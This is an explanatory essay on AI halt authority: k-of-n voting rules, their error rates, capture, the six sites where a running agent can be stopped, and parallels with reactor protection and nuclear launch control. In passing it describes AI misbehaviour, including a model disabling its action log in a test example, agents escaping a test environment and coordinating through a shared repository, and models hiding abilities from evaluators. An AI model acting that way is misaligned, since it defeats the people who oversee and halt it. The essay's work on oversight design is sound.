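# Who should be able to halt frontier AI: any one authority, or several that must agree

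## What is an AI halt, and who could hold the power to order one?

An AI halt is an ordered stop to the training, internal use or deployment of a frontier AI system. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A halt can be partial or complete. Those who could hold the power to order one include the company that built the model, outside experts who test it, courts, regulators, ministers and groups of states. Whether one of them should be able to order a halt alone, or several should have to agree, became a practical question in 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts how a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and how OpenAI suspended some of its own work on a new model in August.

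Training is the computation that produces a model. Internal use is whatever the developer does with the model inside the company, such as testing it or having it write code. Deployment is release to customers or the public. Engineers often divide these stages a little differently. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish restrictions on training, on post-training (further tuning of an existing model) and on inference (running a trained model, which covers both internal use and deployment). Which of these a halt should cover depends on whether a dangerous model already exists, because a ban on new training runs does little about an existing model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep their ability to restrain AI, adds that containing such a model by monitoring what the world's chips run may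 be prohibitively difficult, and that never training it would be far easier. OpenAI's August pause was a partial halt on internal use. It stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls, while development of the model continued.

Deciding on a halt and carrying it out are separate jobs, but the term "kill switch" conflates them. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe a kill switch as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event. This definition doesn't specify who may use the system. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers want kill switches even though it is unclear who would trigger them, what that would set off and when it would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticise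 current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and omitting how the stop would happen. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator.

### Three key-holders and four rules

A key-holder is a person, office, company or state whose decision counts towards ordering a halt. Suppose there are three, the developer of a model, an outside evaluator that tests it, and a government office. The evaluator wants a halt because, it reports, the model switched off the log of its actions during a test. The government office reads the report and agrees. The developer thinks a faulty test set-up produced the result and wants to carry on.

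Under sole authority, the model keeps running if the developer holds the power to halt it and stops if the government office does. Under the any-one rule, the model stops as soon as the evaluator decides it should, before the office has opened the report. If two of the three must agree, it stops only when the office also agrees. Under unanimity, it keeps running because the developer refuses to halt it.

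A halt takes effect once at least k of n key-holders have voted for it. The any-one rule sets k at 1, unanimity sets it at n, and a threshold rule such as two of three sets it in between. Keeping the system running takes n − k + 1 refusals. With three key-holders, that means three refusals under the any-one rule, two under two of three, and one under unanimity. Their votes can fall in eight combinations, from none for a halt to all three.

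| Rule | Whose votes produce a halt | Voting patterns that produce a halt, out of 8 | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole authority (government office) | The office's alone | 4 | Halt |
| Any-one rule | Any of the three | 7 | Halt, at once |
| Two of three | Any two | 4 | Halt, after the office agrees |
| Unanimity | All three | 1 | No halt |

The counts are not probabilities, because three parties who read the same test report will often vote alike. The counts also don't show how easily one person could control the result. Sole authority and two of three both produce a halt in four voting patterns, but a minister who pressures the government office controls every outcome under sole authority, and needs another vote under two of three.

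A developer can ordinarily switch off its own model without anyone's permission, and Perez found no American AI-specific instrument that confers a power to halt a system in operation. Without such a law, the developer has close to sole authority. A statute that let a government office order halts would leave the company's power in place, so either could halt a model alone. A Californian proposal would do roughly this, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to wrest the AI off button from companies"). The developer would have the first duty to contain a failure. The state could issue a binding order if a grave danger arose and the company could not or would not act, and the order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

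So a requirement that several parties agree matters mostly when the developer wants to continue. If the developer is one of those parties and all must agree, it can veto any halt on its own product, which is roughly the power it already has.

Statutes often require one body to involve another, and whether this creates a key-holder depends on the wording. If the government office may order a halt only with the evaluator's agreement, the requirement is called concurrence. An order without that agreement has no effect, so the two operate under unanimity. If the office need only consult the evaluator, it has sole authority but must hear the evaluator's view. Article 82(1) of the European Union's AI Act is an example of consultation. A national market surveillance authority that finds a risk in a high-risk system must require the operator to remove it, even if the system complies with the Act.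 The authority must first consult another public authority, but the article gives that second authority no veto. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has even less power. It can send an alert about a general-purpose model, but as Perez notes, it cannot compel anyone to act on it.

### How each rule can go wrong

In the example, stopping the model was a false halt if the developer was right about the faulty test, and letting it run was a missed halt if the evaluator was right. A deadlock is a missed halt that happens because the required key-holders did not agree or nobody could reach them in time. It can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If two of the three key-holders must agree, an evaluator who raises the alarm on a Saturday may find the developer opposed and the government office closed.

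A key-holder is captured when its decisions come to serve an interest other than the one it was given the power to serve. All three parties in the example could be captured. The developer earns money from the model, the evaluator may depend on the developer for its next contract, and the office may answer to a minister who favours a rival firm. A captured party can halt a harmless system by itself under the any-one rule, and can block a halt of a dangerous one under unanimity.

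Giving many people the power to halt an AI also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man had fallen at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt was tightening around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, which was available to all of them. The man died ten days later. Wider distribution also gives an impostor more people to impersonate. Perez cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

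### Six places to stop a running agent

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It has two main parts. A model produces text, including requests for actions such as sending an email. A conventional program, which holds the passwords and accounts, carries out those requests. The two usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene.

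| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Ends new instructions | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | The program may retry, or switch to another tool | Deployer (the firm using the agent) |
| The program's server | Shuts down the program | A fresh copy can start elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
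| The model's servers | Ends the model's replies | The program, with requests already under way | Model provider |
| Computing hardware | Withholds the processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Cuts the electricity | Effects elsewhere; records may be lost | Utility or data centre |

Perez presents the list as schematic, and a July 2026 incident revealed another site. OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment coordinated through a shared repository of software components, where they could also be cut off. A halt at any site cannot recall messages or payments already sent.

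The physical sites look the most decisive but are the least ready. Cutting grid power may achieve little at first. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal for chip operating licences from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A chip would stop working unless someone renewed its authorisation, so a key-holder could cause a halt by doing nothing. The think tank believes that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. In 2025, however, Barnett and colleagues rated controls inside the hardware as low in readiness, their label for technology that lacks even working prototypes. They rated controls at the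 level of the data centre as high.

The table implies that even an authority that can order a halt alone may need several firms to carry it out. Suppose the government office in the example has sole authority and orders a halt on an agent. Its order must reach the developer, which controls the model, and the deployer and cloud operator, which control the program and its tools. If any of these firms refuses or is slow, part of the agent remains in place, so a complete halt requires something close to unanimity among them. The halt may therefore fail even without a deadlock over whether to order it.

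In the EU, four actors can each order or carry out some kind of stop: the human overseer of a high-risk system, its deployer, its provider and the market surveillance authority. This resembles a rule that lets any one authority order a halt, except that each actor reaches only its own part. Perez observes that the AI Act links the four through duties to notify one another, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. Purely voluntary groups can't compel their members to act. Security firms and internet registries formed such a group to fight the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

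A halt can also go further than the order requires. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Perez proposes that legislators require whoever controls each site to maintain the ability to stop, and that they give a public agency emergency power over the infrastructure. Existing law falls far short of this. Only seven of the forty AI-governance instruments he surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none provides for halting several sites at once.

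### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out how much this matters in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his coding scheme and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez either judged the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance, the last of which settled any remaining doubt against his thesis. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

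In 972 of those, about 80%, no stop occurred. Action taken after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, when a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, the mall docked its robots within days, but the case counts as no stop. Among the 241 stops, private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product, were the most common, at 76. Agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34 cases. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the kill switch in the narrow sense, were the least common, at 32.

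In 340 of the 972 failures, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. This split seems to strongly support settling who holds the power to order a halt, but it reverses for agents, where authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Frontier systems increasingly work as agents, so the agent cases are the better guide to them. In most of those cases, someone with full authority to order a halt would have lacked the technology to carry it out.

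The database contains reported harms and is unlikely to include a stop that prevented one, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for AI systems at large. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The large share of legal gaps also depends partly on a coding rule that classified harms from AI-made content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who sees deepfakes as mainly a technical problem would get a very different split.

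The record also contains little evidence about frontier AI. Of the 1,213 incidents, only 120 involved agents, and only two involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it. The five categories of stop do not distinguish halts ordered by one person from halts that several people had to approve.

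## How do the errors change with the number of key-holders who must agree?

The incident record cannot show whether halts that one person ordered went better than halts that several people approved, but probability theory allows a rough comparison. Suppose that n key-holders vote, that at least k must vote for a halt, and that each does so with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a halt is then:

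P(halt) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Here i is the number of votes for a halt, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of n. The rest of the term is the chance that those i vote to halt and the others don't. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use the same formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* for a committee that accepts or rejects investment projects.

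The value of p depends on whether the danger is real. Suppose each of three key-holders votes to halt 80% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not. If two of the three must agree, a real danger leads to exactly two votes with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 and three votes with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so they halt the system 89.6% of the time. When there is no danger, they halt it with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If any one key-holder can halt the system, it keeps running only when nobody votes to halt. The chance of a halt is then 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% when the danger is real and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, when it is not.

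| Rule | Real dangers halted | Real dangers missed | False halts when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring a second vote makes false halts about 20 times rarer and missed halts 13 times more common. Requiring all three votes nearly eliminates false halts, but the key-holders then miss almost half of the real dangers.

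These are chances per vote, and they accumulate. If the three key-holders vote every month on a model that is safe all year, and their errors are independent from one vote to the next, the chance that they halt it at least once is 84% under the any-one rule, 8% under two of three and 0.15% under unanimity.

### Adding key-holders

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about such votes in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. The key-holders in the example meet his condition, since each is right 80% of the time when there is a danger and 95% of the time when there is none. So a majority vote of five makes fewer errors of both kinds than a majority vote of three. It halts 94.2% of real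 dangers and calls a false halt in 0.1% of cases where there is no danger.

If a danger is so hard to see that each key-holder will probably miss it, though, the same theorem implies that a majority is even more likely to miss it. Suppose each key-holder recognises the danger 40% of the time. A rule that requires two of three to agree will halt it 35% of the time, and one that requires three of five will halt it 32% of the time. If any one of three could order the halt, the rate would be 78%. A majority rule is therefore a poor choice for a danger that most competent observers would miss.

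Adding key-holders makes false halts much more common under the any-one rule and missed dangers much more common under unanimity. With ten key-holders, the any-one rule produces false halts 40% of the time, which is an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Under unanimity, the ten halt only 11% of real dangers. Sah and Stiglitz show, using an approximation to the formula, that the best k rises with n, but by less. For example, any two of five halt 99.3% of real dangers and order false halts 2.3% of the time. Both error rates are lower than with any one of three. Sah and Stiglitz also say that a group could make its decisions practically error-free if evaluation cost nothing. Evaluating frontier AI is expensive because every added key-holder needs access to the model and staff who can test it.

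The same economists, Sah and Stiglitz, had earlier compared the two extremes in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They call an organisation a polyarchy if any one of several units can approve a project alone, and a hierarchy if every level must approve it. If the project is a halt, a polyarchy follows the any-one rule and a hierarchy follows unanimity. With the same people and the same projects, a polyarchy approves more of the good projects and more of the bad ones than a hierarchy does.

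The table's figures hold only if p stays the same across rules, and people may behave differently under different rules. In a draft of that article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let each unit choose how much evidence to demand. Units in a polyarchy demanded more, because nobody would recheck their approvals and some of the projects they saw were another unit's rejects. With this adjustment, a polyarchy does not necessarily approve more projects. An evaluator who can halt a model alone may likewise demand stronger evidence, which would lower both its 80% and its 5%. An evaluator whose vote is one of three may vote to halt more readily, a form of strategic voting.

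### What the errors cost

Choosing a rule requires estimating how likely the danger is and how much worse a missed halt would be than a false one. Suppose the chance of danger is 1%, a false halt does 1 unit of harm, and a missed halt does r units. The expected harm of a rule is then 0.01 × (chance of a missed halt) × r, plus 0.99 × (chance of a false halt).

| Rule | Expected cost of missed halts | Expected cost of false halts |
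|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.01 × 0.008 × r = 0.00008r | 0.99 × 0.1426 = 0.14120 |
| Two of three | 0.01 × 0.104 × r = 0.00104r | 0.99 × 0.00725 = 0.00718 |
| All three | 0.01 × 0.488 × r = 0.00488r | 0.99 × 0.000125 = 0.00012 |

Unanimity and two of three have the same expected loss when 0.00488r + 0.00012 = 0.00104r + 0.00718, or r ≈ 1.8. Two of three and the any-one rule have the same expected loss when 0.00104r + 0.00718 = 0.00008r + 0.14120, or r ≈ 140. So unanimity has the lowest expected loss only if a missed halt does less than about 1.8 times as much damage as a false one. Two of three has the lowest from there up to about 140 times, and the any-one rule has the lowest beyond that. If a false halt costs a developer $100 million in lost business, the any-one rule has the lowest expected loss once a missed halt would cost more than about $14 billion.

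Above a ratio of about 10,600, or roughly $1 trillion in the same example, even the any-one rule is too permissive. Not running the system at all would be cheaper, even if no key-holder objects, because there is still a small chance that all three have missed something.

The cases where the key-holders disagree, which Sah and Stiglitz call mixed reviews, make the reason for these boundaries easier to see. If all three vote to halt, the chance of danger rises from 1% to 98%, and if two do, it rises to 35%. If only one does, it falls to 0.7%, because the two key-holders who saw nothing outweigh the one who did. Halting on a lone alarm therefore makes sense only if a missed halt would be at least about 140 times as harmful as a false one.

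The boundaries also move with the initial chance of danger. If that chance is 10% rather than 1%, two of three has the lowest expected loss at ratios between about 0.2 and 13. If it is 0.1%, the range is about 19 to 1,400. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a frontier model is dangerous enough to need a halt, so two people who agree on how bad each error is could still favour different rules, and each could be right given their own estimate of the danger.

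### Captured key-holders

So far we have assumed that every key-holder is honest. A captured key-holder votes as someone else wishes, whatever the evidence, so the formula doesn't apply to them. If k of n key-holders must agree, it takes k captured key-holders to force a halt and n − k + 1 to block one.

| Rule | Captured key-holders who can force a halt | Captured key-holders who can block one |
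|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

A rule that requires k of n key-holders to agree can prevent c captured members from either forcing a halt or blocking one only if k is at least c + 1 and n is at least 2c + 1. Three is therefore the smallest group that can withstand one captured member, and only if two must agree. Withstanding two captured members takes five key-holders, three of whom must agree.

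One captured key-holder can still do some damage under a two-of-three rule. If it always votes to halt, only one of the other two needs to agree. The group then halts 96% of real dangers, but its rate of false halts rises from 0.7% to 9.8%. If the captured key-holder always refuses, the other two must both agree, and they halt only 64% of real dangers.

The number of key-holders can also overstate the protection, which depends on how many separate interests someone would have to win over. If one key-holder is an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract and another is a board member whom the developer appoints, the developer could capture both.

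An attacker may also target whatever counts the votes instead of the voters. Perez describes Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency, and investigators found it only because it shut the plant down by accident. If one company's software or one official's office tallies the votes for an AI halt, whoever controls that tally has nearly sole authority.

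### A rule for halting is also a rule for continuing

If any one of three key-holders may halt a system, it keeps running only while all three are willing to let it. In general, with n key-holders, requiring k votes to halt is the same as requiring n − k + 1 votes to continue. A two-of-three rule therefore requires two votes either to halt or to continue.

Sah and Stiglitz found the same symmetry between approvals and vetoes. An organisation in which any unit can approve a project behaves like one in which a project goes ahead unless every unit vetoes it. They say this holds only if coordination uses no resources. Otherwise, the two can differ a great deal in practice.

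With a halt, the main difference is how the rule counts a key-holder who doesn't respond. Suppose two of three key-holders must agree, and each is unreachable 10% of the time. If the system runs until two people vote to stop it, an absent key-holder counts as a vote to continue, and the group halts 81% of real dangers, down from 90% when everyone is reachable. If the system runs only while two people keep authorising it, an absent key-holder counts as a vote to halt. The group then halts 91% of real dangers, but false halts rise from 0.7% to 5.7%. Chips with an operating licence that several parties had to renew would work in this second way.

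This makes it easy to misread a proposal. If a law requires three bodies to all approve each further month of training, any one of them can halt the training. But the law may look like a demand for consensus, which people tend to associate with slow and cautious use of power.

### When key-holders rely on the same evidence

The formula also assumes that the key-holders err independently, which is the least realistic assumption in the example. In the earlier case of the model that switched off its log, the government office agreed to a halt after reading the evaluator's report, so both votes relied on the same evidence. If the test set-up was faulty, as the developer believed, both votes were wrong for the same reason.

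If the three key-holders always read the same evaluation and draw the same conclusion from it, they act as one person, and every rule halts 80% of real dangers and produces false halts 5% of the time. Now suppose they share a reading on only one occasion in ten and judge independently on the other nine.

| Rule | Always independent: dangers halted / false halts | Shared reading 10% of the time | Always shared |
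|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% / 14.3% | 97.3% / 13.3% | 80% / 5% |
| Two of three | 89.6% / 0.7% | 88.6% / 1.2% | 80% / 5% |
| All three | 51.2% / 0.01% | 54.1% / 0.5% | 80% / 5% |

Even a little sharing greatly increases whichever error a rule was meant to make rare. False halts under unanimity become about 40 times more common, and missed halts under the any-one rule more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.7%. The error rates under the two-of-three rule change less, partly because they were less extreme to begin with.

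Relying on the same test can also limit how many dangers the group halts. If a model conceals a dangerous ability from the test in one of every ten dangerous cases, key-holders who rely on that test can halt at most 90% of dangerous cases, no matter how many key-holders there are.

### How reactors and process plants count votes

Engineers have had to choose k and n for decades when designing nuclear reactors and process plants, which shut down automatically when instruments detect a fault. The instruments' errors follow the same arithmetic as key-holders' errors, although instruments have no interests of their own. Engineers call the automatic shutdown a trip and an unnecessary one a spurious trip.

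*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compares three sensor arrangements. With only one sensor, the reactor is unprotected if that sensor fails in a way that prevents a shutdown. With two sensors, either of which can shut down the reactor, one false signal causes an unnecessary shutdown. With three, of which two must agree, a single faulty sensor can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a necessary shutdown.

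Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false signal and a 1% chance of missing a real fault. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, spurious trips occur 2% of the time and missed trips 0.01% of the time. If two of three sensors must agree, both rates are 0.03%. Moving from the first arrangement to the second triples the rate of missed trips but cuts the rate of spurious trips by a factor of more than 60.

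The fourth sensor is there for maintenance. To test one channel of a two-of-three system, technicians put it in the tripped position, where it counts as a vote for shutdown, and either of the other two can then trip the reactor alone. This happened at Turkey Point in Florida in August 1979, according to the NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979). During a test of channel C, a spurious signal on channel A supplied the second vote and shut down Unit 4 at full power. The unit then lost its outside electricity supply, so the false halt was not harmless either. Idaho National Laboratory found that protection systems were the second most common source of reactor trips, after feedwater problems, and that the overwhelming majority of those trips occurred during maintenance or testing. With four channels and a two-of-four rule, technicians can take one channel out of service and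 still have a two-of-three system. A group of AI key-holders would face the same problem when a member is ill, has a conflict of interest or is newly appointed, and a spare member would solve it the same way.

Two other features of the reactor design also apply to AI. First, the system trips if it loses power, so silence counts as a vote to stop. Perez describes the same fail-safe arrangement in process plants, where a lost signal commonly drives the process towards a safe state. Second, two channels must agree about the same quantity. As the NRC explains, one low pressure reading and one alarm about something else do not cause a trip. Designers of an AI rule would have to decide whether key-holders must likewise agree on the reason for a halt. If the evaluator wants a halt because of the missing log and the government office wants one because of the model's knowledge of biology, it isn't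 obvious whether that counts as agreement.

Redundant sensors protect against independent faults, but engineers do not assume that faults are independent. When a single cause disables several components at once, they call it a common-cause failure. Bäckström, He and colleagues, who work for a company that makes risk-analysis software, argue in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (2026) that analysts should give redundancy partial credit. They reason that an analyst who gives it full credit will overlook real risks, and one who gives it none cannot tell which safety investments are worth making.

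The standard method, called the alpha-factor model, splits each component's chance of failure into an independent part and parts that it shares with others. The split uses operating records of how many components failed together. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the fractions of failure events that involved one, two and three components in a group of three. If each component fails with probability Q, a shared cause disables all three with probability:

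3α₃ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃) × Q

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of failure events disable one component, 3% disable two and 2% disable all three, and that each component's total chance of failure, Q, is 1%. The chance of a triple failure from a shared cause is then 0.056%. Independent failures would disable all three components 0.0001% of the time, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk of a triple failure, even though only 2% of failure events involve all three. If an operator finds one component broken and doesn't know why, the chance that a shared cause has disabled all three rises to 5.6%. The software that Bäckström and colleagues describe lets operators rule this out by testing the other components. Likewise, if one key-holder's evaluation turns out to be flawed, it is sensible to check the other key-holders' evaluations before relying on their votes.

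Operating experience supports this. *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2001) examined the protection systems of American reactors built by Combustion Engineering, using records from 1984 to 1998. The study's executive summary, the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System*, gives the average chance that a system fails to trip the reactor when needed as about seven in a million, assuming no operator steps in. Common-cause failures account for about 99% of that. The relays and circuit breakers that carry out the trip contributed most, rather than the sensors that vote on it. Including an operator who can trip the reactor by hand lowered the estimate by 13% to 78%, depending on the design.

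The analysts estimated these percentages with a model fitted to component records, because there were hardly any real failures to count. Only two of the component failures were discovered during an actual trip, and neither had a common cause. Most of the common-cause events were partial, such as wear that had affected several parts at once. Key-holders who rarely vote would leave even less data for estimating how often they err together.

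Engineers guard against common-cause failures by adding a system of a different kind. After studies showed how much of the risk came from reactors failing to shut down automatically, American regulations required a second shutdown system, independent of the first. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, according to the NRC, the second system activates when two of four pressure instruments agree. It cuts power to the control rods through separate switches, so it still works if the usual breakers all jam. The regulations did not require separate sensors, so two systems with different switches can still depend on the same readings.

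Software makes this harder because identical copies contain identical mistakes. The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2015), a draft guide for reviewing digital safety systems, warns that a software error could defeat hardware redundancy. A related NRC draft adds that a shared fault can set off a safety system when nothing is wrong, so it can cause a false halt as well as a missed one.

AI key-holders would differ in kind if they relied on different evidence. One might run its own tests on the model, another examine its internal workings, and a third study records of how it behaves in use. Three such key-holders are worth more than five who receive the same report from the developer. The three would still not be fully independent, since a model that can tell when someone is examining it could mislead more than one of them at once.

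## What do the several keys in nuclear command protect against?

Nuclear forces use several keys to keep anyone from firing a weapon without authority, whereas reactor designers count votes to shut a machine down. In the United States the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the other key-holders act only after that decision. Their keys protect against a rogue officer, a thief or an ally acting alone, but offer almost no protection against a president who decides badly.

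### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, both people must know the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised action. If a technician opens a panel that the job doesn't call for, the partner has to know enough to object.

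Two officers staff each underground launch centre for the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, and they must turn their keys in unison to launch. At Delta One, a former Minuteman launch centre, the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Because both officers must agree, one who is malicious, deranged or under threat cannot launch alone.

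Two officers who conspire can defeat the two-person rule, so the military screens everyone who works with the weapons. Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, reports that the screening removes people who might launch without an order and also people who might hesitate when they receive one. So the second officer is there to confirm that the order is genuine, and the Air Force considers officers unreliable if they want to debate whether the strike is wise.

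### A lock whose code is somewhere else

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. A higher authority holds the code and releases it to the crew along with the order to fire. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that recent codes have 6 or 12 digits and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones. If a lock allowed ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. The inner workings are secret, so Bellovin, a computer scientist who relied on public documents, could only offer hypotheses about them.

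The two-person rule fails if both people are disloyal, whereas a PAL is meant to work even if everyone at the site is. A mutinous unit, or an enemy that overran the base, would have the weapon without the code. Some mechanical locks allowed both protections at once, because officers could divide the five-number combination between two people.

The PAL originated with American nuclear weapons in Europe. By the end of the 1950s, the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, some of them assigned to allied forces, although under American law only the president could authorise their use. In 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had two consultants look into coded locks and, after inspecting NATO installations, recommended electronic devices to the president. Bellovin says the original motive for the PAL was control over allies.

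On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those with American forces. Kennedy was choosing the widest of five options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out a week earlier. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

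1. stop a psychotic individual from using a weapon
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least partly. Meeting the fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

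Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, a superior could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, and control would then be no tighter than before the lock existed. The protection a PAL provides therefore depends on who is given the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set its launch code to eight zeros so that crews would never be without it. Bellovin repeats the claim about the zeros in his history, but in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) he objects that Blair had confused PALs with other systems for controlling use. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

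Commanders resented the suggestion that their own troops could not be trusted, and they feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, they accepted the locks because locked weapons could go nearer the front without the risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. The programme moved slowly even though it received the highest national priority in March 1963. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

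### From the president's decision to the missile

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces how a launch order travels.

1. Military and civilian advisers join an emergency conference, either because sensors have detected an attack or because the president has raised the subject unprompted. The president may ask for their advice, ignore it or not seek it.
2. The president chooses from a book of prepared strikes or asks for a new one, then reads a code from a card known as the biscuit. The code proves who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon.
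3. A command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and broadcasts it to the crews. This can take a minute.
4. Each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message.
5. If the codes match, the missile crews enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles with further codes from the message and turn their keys at the appointed time.

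Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

The president may consult others before ordering a nuclear launch but does not have to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need generals or Congress to agree, and neither can overrule the order. No one else has to agree until officers authenticate the order, and they have to agree only that it really came from the president.

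The law leaves room for refusal, because officers must disobey an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general, once headed Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command. He told Knight-Boyle in an interview that an officer who received an unexpected launch order should ask the president for more information rather than refuse. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to refusal. The crews cannot judge whether an order is legal, because they have almost no idea why it was given. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told a Senate committee in 2017 that orders arriving through the chain of command are presumed legal.

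Senior officials have twice tried to add a key-holder informally. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if President Trump ordered a launch in the last days of his first term. As Knight-Boyle notes, the officers had no duty to comply in either case.

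Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that earlier reforms aimed to prevent an unauthorised launch, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Bills now before Congress differ in whether they would create a new key-holder. One would bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war, which would in effect require Congress to agree. Another would only require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order to use a nuclear weapon without such a declaration, which would not give Congress the power to block the order.

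The usual defence of sole authority is speed. A president who faces incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide, and critics generally accept that this leaves no time to seek approval. The argument is much weaker for a first strike, because the president does not have to decide in minutes.

### How the launch centres vote

Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. A launch therefore requires unanimity within a crew, but agreement among only two of the five crews.

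Knight-Boyle calculates that a launch could go ahead even if six officers refused, if those six made up three whole crews, because the two remaining crews would be enough to vote for it. Four refusals could be more effective if they came from four different crews, because only one crew could then vote. Even that might not prevent a launch, because an airborne command post can also launch the missiles.

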